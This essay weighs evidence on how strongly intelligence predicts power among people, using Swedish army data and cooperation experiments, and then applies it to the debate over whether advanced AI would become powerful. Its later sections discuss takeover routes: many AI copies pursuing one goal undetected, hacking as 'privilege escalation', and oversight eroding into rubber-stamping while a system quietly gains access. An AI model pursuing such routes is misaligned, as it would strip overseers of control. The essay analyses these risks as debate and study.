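A job that demands several qualities can't select as strongly for any one of them. At 18, the future heads of large companies were well above average in nearly everything the army measured: 1.0 SD above the mean in cognitive ability, 1.3 in noncognitive ability and 0.7 in both height and cardiovascular fitness. Their muscle strength was about average.

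Adams and colleagues' weights for becoming a chief executive show how this works. Leaving out height, which counts for little, they give

combined score = 0.58 × noncognitive ability + 0.31 × cognitive ability

If the two traits are uncorrelated, the SD of the combined score is √(0.58² + 0.31²), or 0.66. Cognitive ability then correlates with the combined score at 0.31 / 0.66 = 0.47, and noncognitive ability at 0.58 / 0.66 = 0.88. The 0.1 percent of men with the highest combined scores average 3.37 SD above the mean. Multiplying this by the two correlations gives averages of 1.6 SD above the mean in cognitive ability and 3.0 SD in noncognitive ability. So even if leaders were exactly the men with the highest combined scores, their average IQ would be only about 124.

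Real company heads fall far short of this. The shortfall grows when the calculation accounts for the fact that they are rarer than one in a thousand and that the two traits correlate at about 0.39.

| Average, in SDs above the mean | Cognitive | Noncognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 1,000, traits uncorrelated | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Best 1 in 8,600, traits uncorrelated | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Best 1 in 8,600, traits correlated at 0.39 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
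| Actual heads of large companies | 1.0 | 1.3 |

On both traits, the actual company heads are a little over a third of the way to the figures in the third row. This is what the model predicts if the combined score correlates with success at about 0.36. The two traits would then account for about 13 percent of the variation in who gets to the top. The other 87 percent would be luck and everything the army didn't measure, such as ambition, contacts, experience and knowledge of an industry. The calculation can't separate luck from these other factors.

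Cognitive ability alone correlates with success at about 0.45 for engineers and 0.27 for company heads. With the best weights for each job, the two traits together correlate at about 0.45 and 0.36. Counting both traits therefore roughly halves the gap between the two jobs. For engineers, the interview mark adds almost nothing once the test score is known.

The regressions for chief executives of companies of all sizes show a similar pattern. When cognitive ability is the only trait in the equation, one extra standard deviation raises a man's chance of becoming a chief executive by 0.55 percentage points. Including noncognitive ability and height reduces the effect to 0.31 percentage points. Much of the apparent reward for intelligence in management is therefore a reward for traits that tend to go with it.

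Company heads also don't seem to need to be free of weaknesses. Adams and colleagues ranked men by the worst of their three traits. The median head of a large company beat 90.5 percent of men on that ranking and 95.4 percent on a weighted sum of the traits. If one poor trait ruled a man out, the ranking by worst trait should have placed company heads higher than the weighted sum did.

This explanation would be in doubt if engineering demands just as many qualities that the army didn't record. Patience with detail and a liking for machines might be among them. Engineers would then also be selected on a mixture of qualities, and the difference in cognitive ability would need another cause.

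### Feedback

An engineer can often find out within a day whether a design works. A chief executive who enters a new market may wait years for the result, and even then it may depend more on competitors or interest rates than on the decision. If intelligent people succeed partly by learning faster from their mistakes, they should have a bigger advantage where mistakes show up quickly and clearly.

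The closest thing to a direct test is a set of laboratory experiments at the University of Warwick. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) split students into groups with high and low scores on a test of pattern puzzles, without telling them why. Each group then spent 45 minutes playing a game in which pairs of players could cooperate or exploit each other. The high- and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games. With experience, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring ones, so the difference came from what people learned during the session.

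But the researchers didn't vary the feedback, so this is only suggestive. In other games with the same kind of repeated play, the high and low scorers ended up behaving much the same, so frequent feedback isn't enough to give intelligent people an advantage.

Finance also fits the feedback explanation poorly. Traders and fund managers see prices and profits every day, yet the average score of Swedish finance professionals implies a correlation of only 0.22, half the figure for engineers. One could reasonably reply that feedback must be clear to make a difference, and that market feedback is quick but mostly noise, but this makes the explanation harder to test. A better test would compare people in the same occupation, such as managers whose decisions show results within weeks and managers whose decisions take years. If ability predicted success equally well in both groups, feedback would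 not explain why the link differs between kinds of work.

### Contests and common stock

Sweden's large companies have a fixed number of top jobs, and a parliament has a fixed number of seats, so when one person gets a position, someone else misses out. An engineer's patent, by contrast, usually leaves plenty for others to invent and often gives them something to build on.

In *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones describes two negotiation experiments at Vanderbilt University. In one, students haggled over the price of tin, so every dollar that one gained the other lost. Scores on the GMAT, a business school admissions test, did not predict who got the better price. In the other, pairs negotiated a contract between a shopping-mall developer and a department store, including opening hours, subletting and who would pay for the escalator. Pairs with higher average GMAT scores found more ways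 to increase the deal's combined value to both sides, and the scores predicted this better than personality did.

These results fit the idea that intelligence helps people more in creating value than in capturing it. However, the mall negotiation was also much more complicated than the haggling, and intelligence tests predict how well people handle complexity. Separating the two explanations would require a complicated negotiation in which the total value was fixed.

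Other games suggest that complexity matters more than competition. According to research that Proto and colleagues review, more intelligent players come closer to the best strategy in some strictly competitive games, and do so sooner. In careers, competition for places doesn't weaken the link with ability either. Medical schools have limited places, and physicians have one of the highest correlations in the table.

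So how much ability matters probably depends on how the contest is decided, since a fixed number of posts isn't enough to make ability matter less. People succeed in an exam by giving the best answers, but they win an election or a boardroom appointment by gaining others' support, and rivals can respond by forming alliances or copying a good idea. More ability in the population can produce more inventions, but it can't produce more prime ministers because the number of posts is fixed.

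### Authority from institutions

Most of a chief executive's power comes with the job. The board grants the right to spend the company's money and direct its staff, and can take it away. Only the person in the job has that right, whether they are brilliant or mediocre, so the link between power and ability depends on how institutions choose people for such jobs.

Ownership and descent play a large part in who runs family companies. Adams and colleagues found that in nonfamily companies, one extra SD of cognitive ability in the chief executive went with a company about 24 percent larger. In firms run by a founder or an heir, the figure was 11 or 12 percent. The contrast was greater for noncognitive ability, at 34 percent in nonfamily companies and 6 percent under heirs, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of this difference may arise because family firms are mostly small, so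 there is less variation in size to explain. Still, we would expect this pattern if ability matters less when the position comes with the family.

Institutions can also strengthen the link. A hospital lets only licensed doctors practise, and getting a licence takes years of exams. Authority therefore explains why ability matters less in management than in engineering only if boards and parties choose people for reasons less closely tied to ability than exam results are. This explanation would fail if companies that chose their heads by formal tests of reasoning ended up with heads no abler than those of other companies.

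### Luck and cumulative advantage

Luck weakens the link between ability and success in any career, and more so when its effects last. Suppose ability correlates at 0.2 with how well someone does in a single year, and the rest is luck. If each year brings fresh luck, good and bad years largely cancel out, and ability correlates at 0.67 with average success over twenty years. If the first year's luck determines everything afterwards, the correlation stays at 0.2.

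Adams and colleagues suggest that business careers are closer to the second case. Someone who knows the right people or lands a good internship by chance gets experience early, and a more able person without that experience may never catch up. They did not measure luck or connections, so this is a conjecture about what the measured traits leave unexplained.

Advantages accumulate in scientific careers too, since a successful grant application pays for the results that support the next one. Luck could explain the difference between technical work and management only if its effects lasted longer in management, and nobody seems to have shown that. Comparing people who narrowly won an early opportunity with people who narrowly missed it is one way to test this. Students who just missed a medal at the mathematics Olympiad did as well later as those who just won one, so the effects of that piece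 of luck, at least, faded. If a similar study of first management jobs found that narrow winners and losers had equally good careers ten years later, lasting luck would be a poor explanation of the difference.

Noncognitive ability matters more for company heads than for engineers, so the explanation also can't be that luck outweighs everything else in management. If it did, noncognitive ability would matter less there too.

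### Careers that able people prefer

Perhaps the most intelligent people would make good leaders but don't want the job. Career choices in the Swedish data point that way. Of the roughly 53,000 men who received the top cognitive mark, one in seven became an engineer, compared with one in 32 of all men. One in 28 became a chief executive of a company of any size, compared with one in 49 of all men. Top scorers were therefore more likely than men overall to enter either career, but the difference was much larger for engineering.

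A rough calculation gives an upper estimate of this effect. Suppose that every engineer and physician had ruled out running a large company, and that each would otherwise have been as likely to do so as other men with the same mark. Adding these missing company heads raises the share with the top mark from 17 to 19 percent and the implied correlation from 0.21 to 0.23, which closes only a small part of the gap with the 0.30 for inventors. The true effect of these two professions is probably smaller, since some engineers do go on to run companies.

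Preferences could matter more if many able men in other occupations also avoided leadership. But Adams and colleagues found that a third of the men with a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company were already in corporate management, and only 7 percent were in engineering and 5 percent in medicine. Researchers would need to know what these men wanted at 18 to settle the matter. If ability predicted reaching the top just as weakly among those who had wanted to lead, preferences would not explain the weak link.

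### Individuals and nations

All of these comparisons concern what intelligence does for the person who has it. Jones argues that they miss most of its value, because intelligent people also make those around them more productive. According to Quartz's *Having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you*, Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider found that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent more income within a country but 6 percent more across countries. A 15-point difference means 16 percent more income for a person and 2.4 times as much for a nation.

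Jones proposes several reasons:

- People with higher scores save more. Some of the savings pay for machines and computers in their own country, which raise other people's wages.
- Groups with higher scores cooperate more, which makes for more honest government and better-run businesses.
- Their voters are better informed and, in Jones's view, more likely to support market-oriented policies.
- They do better at work in which one mistake ruins the product, such as making computer chips.
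- People imitate their neighbours, so patient and cooperative habits spread.

Jones adds that everyone draws on a shared stock of knowledge, most of which other people produced and for which they never pay.

Suppose a product needs ten workers and is worthless if any of them makes an error. If each gets the job right 95 percent of the time, 60 percent of the products work. Replacing one worker with someone who is right 99 percent of the time raises this to only 62 percent. Replacing all ten raises it to 90 percent, so an employer who sees only the first replacement would underestimate how much skill matters.

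Differences between countries don't prove that any of this happens, because wealth buys better food, health care and schools, which can raise test scores. Countries with high scores may also have already had better institutions. Jones reports that test scores still predicted prosperity after allowing for region, religion and openness to trade, but such checks can't rule out every other difference. The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, whose work on international school tests Jones relies on, thought comparisons between countries overstated the effect of test scores on growth. Jones accepts that geography, culture and colonialism matter too, and claims only that scores explain about half of the differences between countries.

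### Problems with national IQ data

The IQ figures are a serious problem. Many studies take them from a database that the psychologists Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. Sear (2023) calls the database scientifically flawed and objects that people have used it to argue for a genetic hierarchy of races.

The most detailed criticism concerns how Lynn chose samples from sub-Saharan Africa. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010), in *The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples*, had raters who didn't know the scores judge each sample on five criteria, such as whether the researchers had drawn it at random and whether the people tested were healthy. These criteria barely predicted which samples Lynn and a co-author, Gerhard Meisenberg, had accepted as representative, whereas the average score predicted it very well. Lynn and Meisenberg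 had accepted every sample with an average below 70 and rejected every one above 85. For example, they rejected pupils at a fee-paying Nigerian school, who averaged 96, as an elite group, but accepted two other samples from fee-paying schools, which averaged 59 and 72.

Lynn and Meisenberg estimated the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa at 69 on British norms, while Wicherts and colleagues estimated it at about 80. Even the higher figure is not a sound measure of people's underlying ability, because Wicherts and colleagues had found that a widely used pattern test had rather weak validity in African samples. If scores for poor countries are too low, they can make the link between IQ and wealth look stronger than it is.

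Later editors have revised the database. Warne (2022) says the newest version adds data, corrects errors and removes poorly documented samples, which answers many of the complaints about particular samples. Wicherts said in Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that it still had many of the original flaws, and advised against using it in published research until someone had validated it rigorously. Sear had found 174 studies that used the database and wanted journals to retract them all. Journals had retracted two of them because of the complaints.

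International school tests show a similar pattern, so Jones's case doesn't depend entirely on these figures. Those tests don't rely on the samples Lynn chose, but they can't show whether high scores make countries rich or wealth raises scores.

### Experiments on groups

Experiments can show whether intelligent company makes people better off, at least on a small scale. Proto and colleagues mainly used the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players get 48 points if they cooperate and 25 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 12 and the other gets 50. After each round there is a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, so a pair plays four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 192 points each. A player who defects from the start, and whose partner never cooperates again after the first round, can expect 125.

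High scorers weren't simply nicer people. When asked afterwards, they gave no stronger moral reasons for cooperating than low scorers did. When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both high-scoring and low-scoring groups, apart from one unusual high-scoring session. In two games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, high and low scorers did about equally well.

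The main difference was that players in the low-scoring groups were more likely to defect just after both partners had cooperated, giving up a profitable relationship for two extra points. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to apply it.

Players' earnings also depended on who they played with. Proto and colleagues estimate that a player with a given score earned about 3 points less per round in a low-scoring group than in a mixed one. The gain from being in the mixed group is the kind of benefit Jones has in mind, because the player's own intelligence is the same in both cases.

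A later experiment in Heidelberg, reported in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), assigned 214 people either to groups with similar intelligence scores or to mixed groups. In roughly the first half of the session, high-scoring groups earned about 2.5 points more per round than mixed groups, and low-scoring groups earned 5.6 points less. Low scorers thus gained more from mixing than high scorers lost, and average earnings were higher in the mixed groups. By the second half, high-scoring groups no longer earned more than mixed groups, but low-scoring groups still earned less.

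In mixed groups, high scorers helped partly by being less willing to forgive a partner who had defected, which made defecting less profitable. They showed little sign of exploiting the others. In the mixed sessions at Warwick, high scorers earned more at first, but the two groups' earnings converged by the end.

In the experiments, students played in pairs for small sums, with no leaders, offices or rival groups. The results make Jones's argument about cooperation more believable, but they can't show how large the effect is in a whole country.

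The benefits may also depend on people not knowing who is clever. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers placed less trust in lower-scoring partners. In another game, the players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. When the stakes were fairly equal, high scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred, and coordination broke down.

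## What human differences imply for AI and power

Among Swedish men, test scores matter more for becoming an engineer than for becoming the head of a large company or a member of parliament. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, draws on the same kind of contrast to argue that AI systems can become brilliant at science and technology without becoming powerful. The argument has four steps, though Patel leaves the third unstated:

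1. Among people, power depends only weakly on the kind of intelligence that technical work requires.
2. AI companies are making their systems smarter mainly at technical tasks such as coding.
3. What holds among people also holds for AI systems.
4. So an AI system can become far better than people at technical work without gaining much power.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel doesn't rule out AI that seeks power, and accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

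Whether intelligence brings power depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas of life, then it brings power by definition and, as Patel points out, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped this debate, lists strategy and social manipulation among the abilities that a superintelligent AI might have. Patel's argument challenges the assumption that today's methods of training AI will produce such a system, but it doesn't show that the system would be harmless.

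The computer scientists Barak and Edelman had earlier made a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits when it is finished, such as a bridge design or software, from strategies that produce results only after years. They expect AI to have a large advantage over people in the first kind of work and little or none in the second, so an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

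The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further by recommending that the discussion drop the word "intelligence". They argue that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

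### The evidence about people

The first step is roughly right, but Patel overstates it by suggesting that extreme power might correlate less with technical intelligence than with height. Data from Adams and colleagues suggest otherwise, since cognitive ability counted more than twice as much as height toward becoming a chief executive.

In the Swedish figures that Barak and Edelman use, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees average only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. The two argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

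This test is too strict. Doctors average only about 1.2 SD above the mean in the same figures, even though Barak and Edelman count medicine among the jobs that need more cognitive skill. In the bell-curve model, the heads of Sweden's largest companies, who are one man in 8,600, would average 3 SD above the mean only if the correlation between ability and success were 0.77. A correlation of 0.5, which is higher than the one for engineers, would give an average of about 2 SD.

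Boards and parties choose leaders for several qualities at once, so leaders' average scores also don't show what more intelligence would do for someone whose other traits stayed the same. Cognitive ability still helped men become chief executives when Adams and colleagues held the men's other traits constant.

Barak and Edelman anticipate the objection that companies might do better with more intelligent chief executives, but find it implausible because chief executives are so well paid that companies have every reason to choose the best. But high pay shows only that boards want good leaders, and boards may be poor at recognising them. In the Essex management experiment, for example, wanting the job did not predict talent for it.

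### Training in other skills

The second step concerns what AI companies find easiest to train. Programming is easier to train than corporate strategy because a computer can check within seconds whether a program runs, while nobody can quickly check a ten-year strategy.

Barak and Edelman explain why long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. If the reward comes only at the end of a task, and each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the system would succeed in 37 percent of attempts at a task with 100 actions, but in only one of about 23,000 attempts at a task with 1,000. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position to try another move, but a company can't go back and redo a merger differently.

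But some skills that bring power have quick feedback. A salesperson knows within minutes whether the customer has bought, and a fundraiser knows whether the donor has given. An AI company could train a system on such results as easily as on many technical tasks, and researchers have already tested whether language models can persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity.

Language models also learn from text about far more than engineering, including biographies, political history and advice on managing people. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while future systems will probably train on a trillion. That is 500,000 years' worth (they say 5 million, which doesn't match their own figures). Reading about politics isn't the same as practising it, but few politicians have read even a tiny fraction as much.

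In his Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialised minds at each task. This is a reason to expect AI systems to be specialised. His argument may hold for a single system with a fixed amount of computing power. But a company could connect a system specialised in negotiation to one specialised in chemistry, and the pair would have both skills.

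Rare combinations of skills would also be much easier to reproduce in machines. If three traits are unrelated, only one person in a million is in the top 1 percent for all three, and that person can work in only one place at a time. Once a developer has built one AI system with such a combination, running more copies takes only computing power.

### Beyond the human range

The unstated third step is the weakest. Nearly all of the Nordic men scored within 3 standard deviations of the average, so we can't learn from their careers what happens far outside that range. Muscle strength probably has little to do with which builders get rich, but excavators as strong as hundreds of people changed the whole industry. Excavators don't run construction companies, however, so the comparison also supports the sceptics.

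A weak correlation is compatible with a large effect if the difference in ability is big enough. Suppose the correlation of 0.27 for the heads of large Swedish companies held at every level of ability, and luck and other traits varied as much at each level. A man 10 SD above average in ability would then have about a 15 percent chance of heading a large company, compared with one in 8,600 for men in general. This estimate is unreliable because the relationship may not stay linear that far above average. IQ scores also only rank people, so it isn't clear what 10 SD above average would mean for a machine.

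Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that we picture the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee as about the same size as the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. On this argument, the second gap is trivial compared with the first when measured by number of neurons or amount of evolution. If so, a study of engineers and politicians would cover a tiny part of the possible range of intelligence, and an AI system might pass through that part quickly.

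In chess, though, the human range is wide. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, beginners have a rating of about 800 and the world champion about 2800, and chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. The rating formula gives a player's expected share of the points as

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the number of points by which the opponent's rating is higher. A beginner would score about one point in 100,000 games against the champion. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. The size of the gap between ordinary and exceptional people therefore depends on the task, and nobody has a comparable scale for politics.

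Chess programs have surpassed the best human players, but some tasks may leave little room to do so, because chance limits anyone's performance. Narayanan and Kapoor call this limit irreducible error, and think people are already close to it in forecasting political events and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at either task than trained people, particularly teams with simple software.

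Perfect judgment may improve a forecast of an uncertain event only slightly. One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a perfect forecaster who says 70 percent will average 0.21, while someone who says 60 percent will average 0.22.

Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. The best forecaster in a village is worse than the best in a city, who is worse than the best in the world, and new methods have repeatedly improved on the previous best. Alexander compares assuming that today's best performers have reached the limit to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

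Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never meant a fixed level of human ability, since better polls and training improve people's forecasts and AI tools will too. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of calculation, so a skilled team with fairly simple tools can get nearly all the available accuracy. Alexander agrees that forecasting may have little room for improvement, so they disagree more sharply about persuasion, where neither side can calculate the limit.

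Even the sceptics disagree about the limits of intelligence. Kelly asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the maximum. *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski on his site Idle Words, mocks fears about AI but accepts that no physical law caps intelligence at our level. Cegłowski compares us to the cheetah, which might once have seemed as fast as anything could be, although evolution merely had no direct path to the motorcycle. Yudkowsky satirises the opposite attitude in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a small-town chess player who counts himself in the top tier, although most of his neighbours would name someone else as the local champion.

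### Long-term plans

Barak and Edelman also make an argument that doesn't depend on correlations among people. They think the world is too unpredictable for elaborate long-term strategies to work, however intelligent the strategist. In weather forecasting, for example, complicated models beat simple rules by a wide margin for the next few days, but the advantage disappears as the forecast extends further ahead.

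The mathematics of such systems is discouraging for any planner. If small errors double every T days, a forecast stays useful for about

T × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

days. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days. Barak and Edelman don't claim that companies and countries meet the formal definition of chaos, but they expect extra intelligence to give diminishing returns there for the same reason.

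Barak and Edelman apply this to two imaginary firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this should raise market share, a claim people can check. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody can explain and that works only if everyone follows it to the end. They doubt that boards would trust such a system blindly, and they see little evidence that its strategies would be better.

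Readers of the essay objected that it draws the line between short-term and long-term work in the wrong place. One pointed to the mathematician Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a long-term plan whose value was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many company heads, by contrast, are trying to do well next quarter, and many politicians to win the next election.

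An AI system may also gain an advantage without a long-term strategy. Suppose one company gets 52 percent of its decisions right and its rival 50 percent, and luck affects each decision independently. After 100 decisions each, the first has a 58 percent chance of being ahead. After 1,000 the chance is 81 percent, and after 10,000 it is above 99 percent. Unpredictability therefore protects the rival much less when the outcome depends on thousands of small decisions about prices, hiring and suppliers than when it depends on a few large gambles, such as wars or mergers.

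The comparison between the two firms also assumes that the human chief executive adds something. In chess, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play, presumably because a human partner would no longer help. If the same happened in running a company, the human chief executive would do best to always follow the adviser's recommendations.

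According to the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan himself described in an interview a future in which chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. The executives would still hold office and could refuse the AI's advice, but if they almost never did, it is hard to say how much power they would have.

### Chimpanzees and culture

People who worry about AI often compare humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, yet we decide whether they live in forests or zoos, apparently because we are more intelligent. Something much more intelligent than us might then have the same power over us.

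The writer David Chapman disputes this history in *Better without AI*. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that made us powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than any increase in innate intelligence. Barak and Edelman similarly note that the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, while people's brains have stayed the same. They suggest that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more earlier work, not because he was cleverer.

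This is a good reply to anyone who thinks individual brainpower explains human power, since no genius could invent a gun alone in a forest. But chimpanzees had just as much time and accumulated very little culture, so some innate difference, perhaps the capacity for language, must have allowed humans to accumulate it. Chapman also seems to overstate how equal the two species were, because people with fire and spears had settled Australia tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city.

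The history has mixed implications for AI. Language may have been a one-time step, because a species that can already share any idea gains much less from sharing them slightly better. Barak and Edelman compare it to a threshold in computing. Once a machine is complex enough to run any program, extra complexity doesn't let it compute anything new, and only speed and memory still matter. But Kelly points out that this equivalence ignores time, which is often decisive in practice, since a system that needs a century to find the same answer as its rival is no threat to it.

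If accumulated culture is the source of our power, AI systems already have access to much of it because they learn from the written record. Developers can also give every copy what one copy has learned, while each child has to start again. But AI systems lack the knowledge that people never write down, such as how a particular factory or ministry really works. That could be a large disadvantage at first, but it would shrink as people used AI inside those organisations.

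### Copies and coordination

Patel cites Garett Jones's finding that test scores are linked much more strongly to the wealth of nations than to the income of individuals, and infers that groups of AI systems matter more than any single one. One reader of Patel's essay found this alarming, because thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goal in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. The reader also worried that one system could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for other people.

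Copies of an AI system could also avoid some of the conflicts that weaken human organisations. Managers in a large company spend part of their time protecting their budgets and competing for promotion, and copies might not. But copies don't necessarily share a goal. For example, two companies could use copies of the same model to negotiate against each other.

Copying a system also copies its mistakes. If each copy's errors have a variance of 1, and the errors of any two copies correlate at ρ, the variance of the average answer of n copies is

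ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

If the errors of a thousand AI copies have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their combined judgment is no more accurate than that of two independent advisers. A group of different people might therefore judge some questions better than a much larger group of identical machines. Shared errors matter less for work that can be divided up, such as searching software for security flaws or talking to a million voters individually.

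### Power through technology

Technical ability can bring power without any talent for politics. Patel's own example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Such work gave great power to those who controlled the ships, factories and weapons that came from it, but little to Trevithick himself.

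The first question for AI is therefore who controls what the systems produce. If a company's AI designs a better weapon or a cheaper battery, the power initially goes to the company or its government, much as an employer can take over an engineer's patent. The sceptics may be right about the AI system and still miss a large shift of power among people. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics, but military AI is where technical superiority most directly becomes power over others.

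An AI system could also use technical skill to take control that nobody gave it. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* borrows from a fantasy novel the distinction between inherent power, which people have in themselves, and granted power, which others lend them. Its title comes from computer security, where "privilege escalation" means breaking into parts of a system that one has no permission to use. Barak and Edelman list hacking among the skills of engineers rather than leaders. That is true of the job, but someone who breaks into a bank's computers can move its money without being appointed to run the bank.

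They answer that defenders will have AI too, and could use it to write software with mathematical proofs that certain attacks are impossible. That would help a great deal if organisations replaced their vulnerable systems in time, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from tricking an employee who has legitimate access.

Patel's automated firms raise a similar problem. A company that outcompetes its rivals can buy land, pay lobbyists and become too important to close. If AI systems make its decisions, they may gain influence over all of this without outwitting anyone. Shareholders and courts would still have legal powers over the company, so the outcome would depend on whether they could understand its decisions well enough to use those powers.

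### Experiments and institutions

Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Kelly argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading the existing research, because nobody has yet collected the necessary data. In the original essay on thinkism, on the same website, The Technium, Kelly attributes the mistake to confusing intelligence with work.

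A formula from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much difference this makes. If a share x of a project's time goes on things other than thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (x + (1 − x) / s)

times faster. If experiments and construction take 40 percent of the time, thinking ten times faster makes the project 2.2 times faster, and even instant thinking would make it only 2.5 times faster.

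But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. If an AI system thought instantly and chose experiments so well that it needed only half as many, the same project would go five times faster. Alexander makes a similar point about learning. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop, as an example of how slowly AI learns in the real world when mistakes are dangerous. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently those systems learned rather than a law of nature.

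In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Fukuyama thinks the main obstacles are political. Engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Many poor cities lack one because residents don't want to pay higher charges, unionised workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities and, in some places, armed gangs profit from selling water. He concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have no way to overcome them.

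The example is convincing about technical knowledge but less so about intelligence more broadly. Cities that now have clean water once faced some of the same opposition, and people there overcame it with money, bargaining, persuasion and sometimes force. An AI system with no money or authority would have to get them from someone, and Patel and the critics disagree about whether it could.

Cegłowski argues that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee the power to persuade, since even Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into its carrier. Barak and Edelman make the same point about getting a dog to give up a bone. Pet owners do manage both, usually with food, and they also decide where the animal lives. In another of Cegłowski's examples, Australian troops with machine guns failed to defeat the emus that were ruining farmers' crops in the 1930s, though people still decided how to use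 the land.

Institutions can also refuse to trust AI or withdraw their trust later. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system access only to what it needs, auditing it and building automatic shutoffs. They add in their guide that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, lost its licence after taking more risks than its rival Waymo, and was due to close in 2025.

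Competition may weaken these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that when a person has to approve every decision by an AI system, the person often starts approving decisions without checking them, or the company loses out to a less careful rival. They expect lighter forms of oversight to work because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. That reasoning is persuasive for errors that customers and regulators can see, but less so for a system that does its job well while slowly gaining access and influence.

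### Do technologists overrate intelligence?

Some sceptics also suggest that people who build AI overrate intelligence because it brought them their own success. Kelly remarks that the belief that thinking is a cure-all is popular with "guys who like to think". Fukuyama describes Silicon Valley as a cathedral for the worship of geniuses, and adds that software has misled people there because it spreads much more easily than physical products.

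Cegłowski's version contrasts two ways of judging strange ideas. The inside view means examining the arguments, while the outside view means looking at who holds them and how they behave. In his example, if visitors in robes give you an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, you should still suspect a cult. He says that many believers in superintelligence are extremely clever, and that very clever people may be especially good at talking themselves and others into things. Nielsen's *Superintelligence* (2022) quotes Cegłowski's comparison of AI risk to "string theory for programmers". Boing Boing's *AI Alarmism* (2016) quotes another part of the talk, where he complains that the belief makes AI research seem more important than poverty, malaria or war.

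Another sceptic, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, writes in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that advanced AI will not produce a "singleton", a single system that takes over the world.

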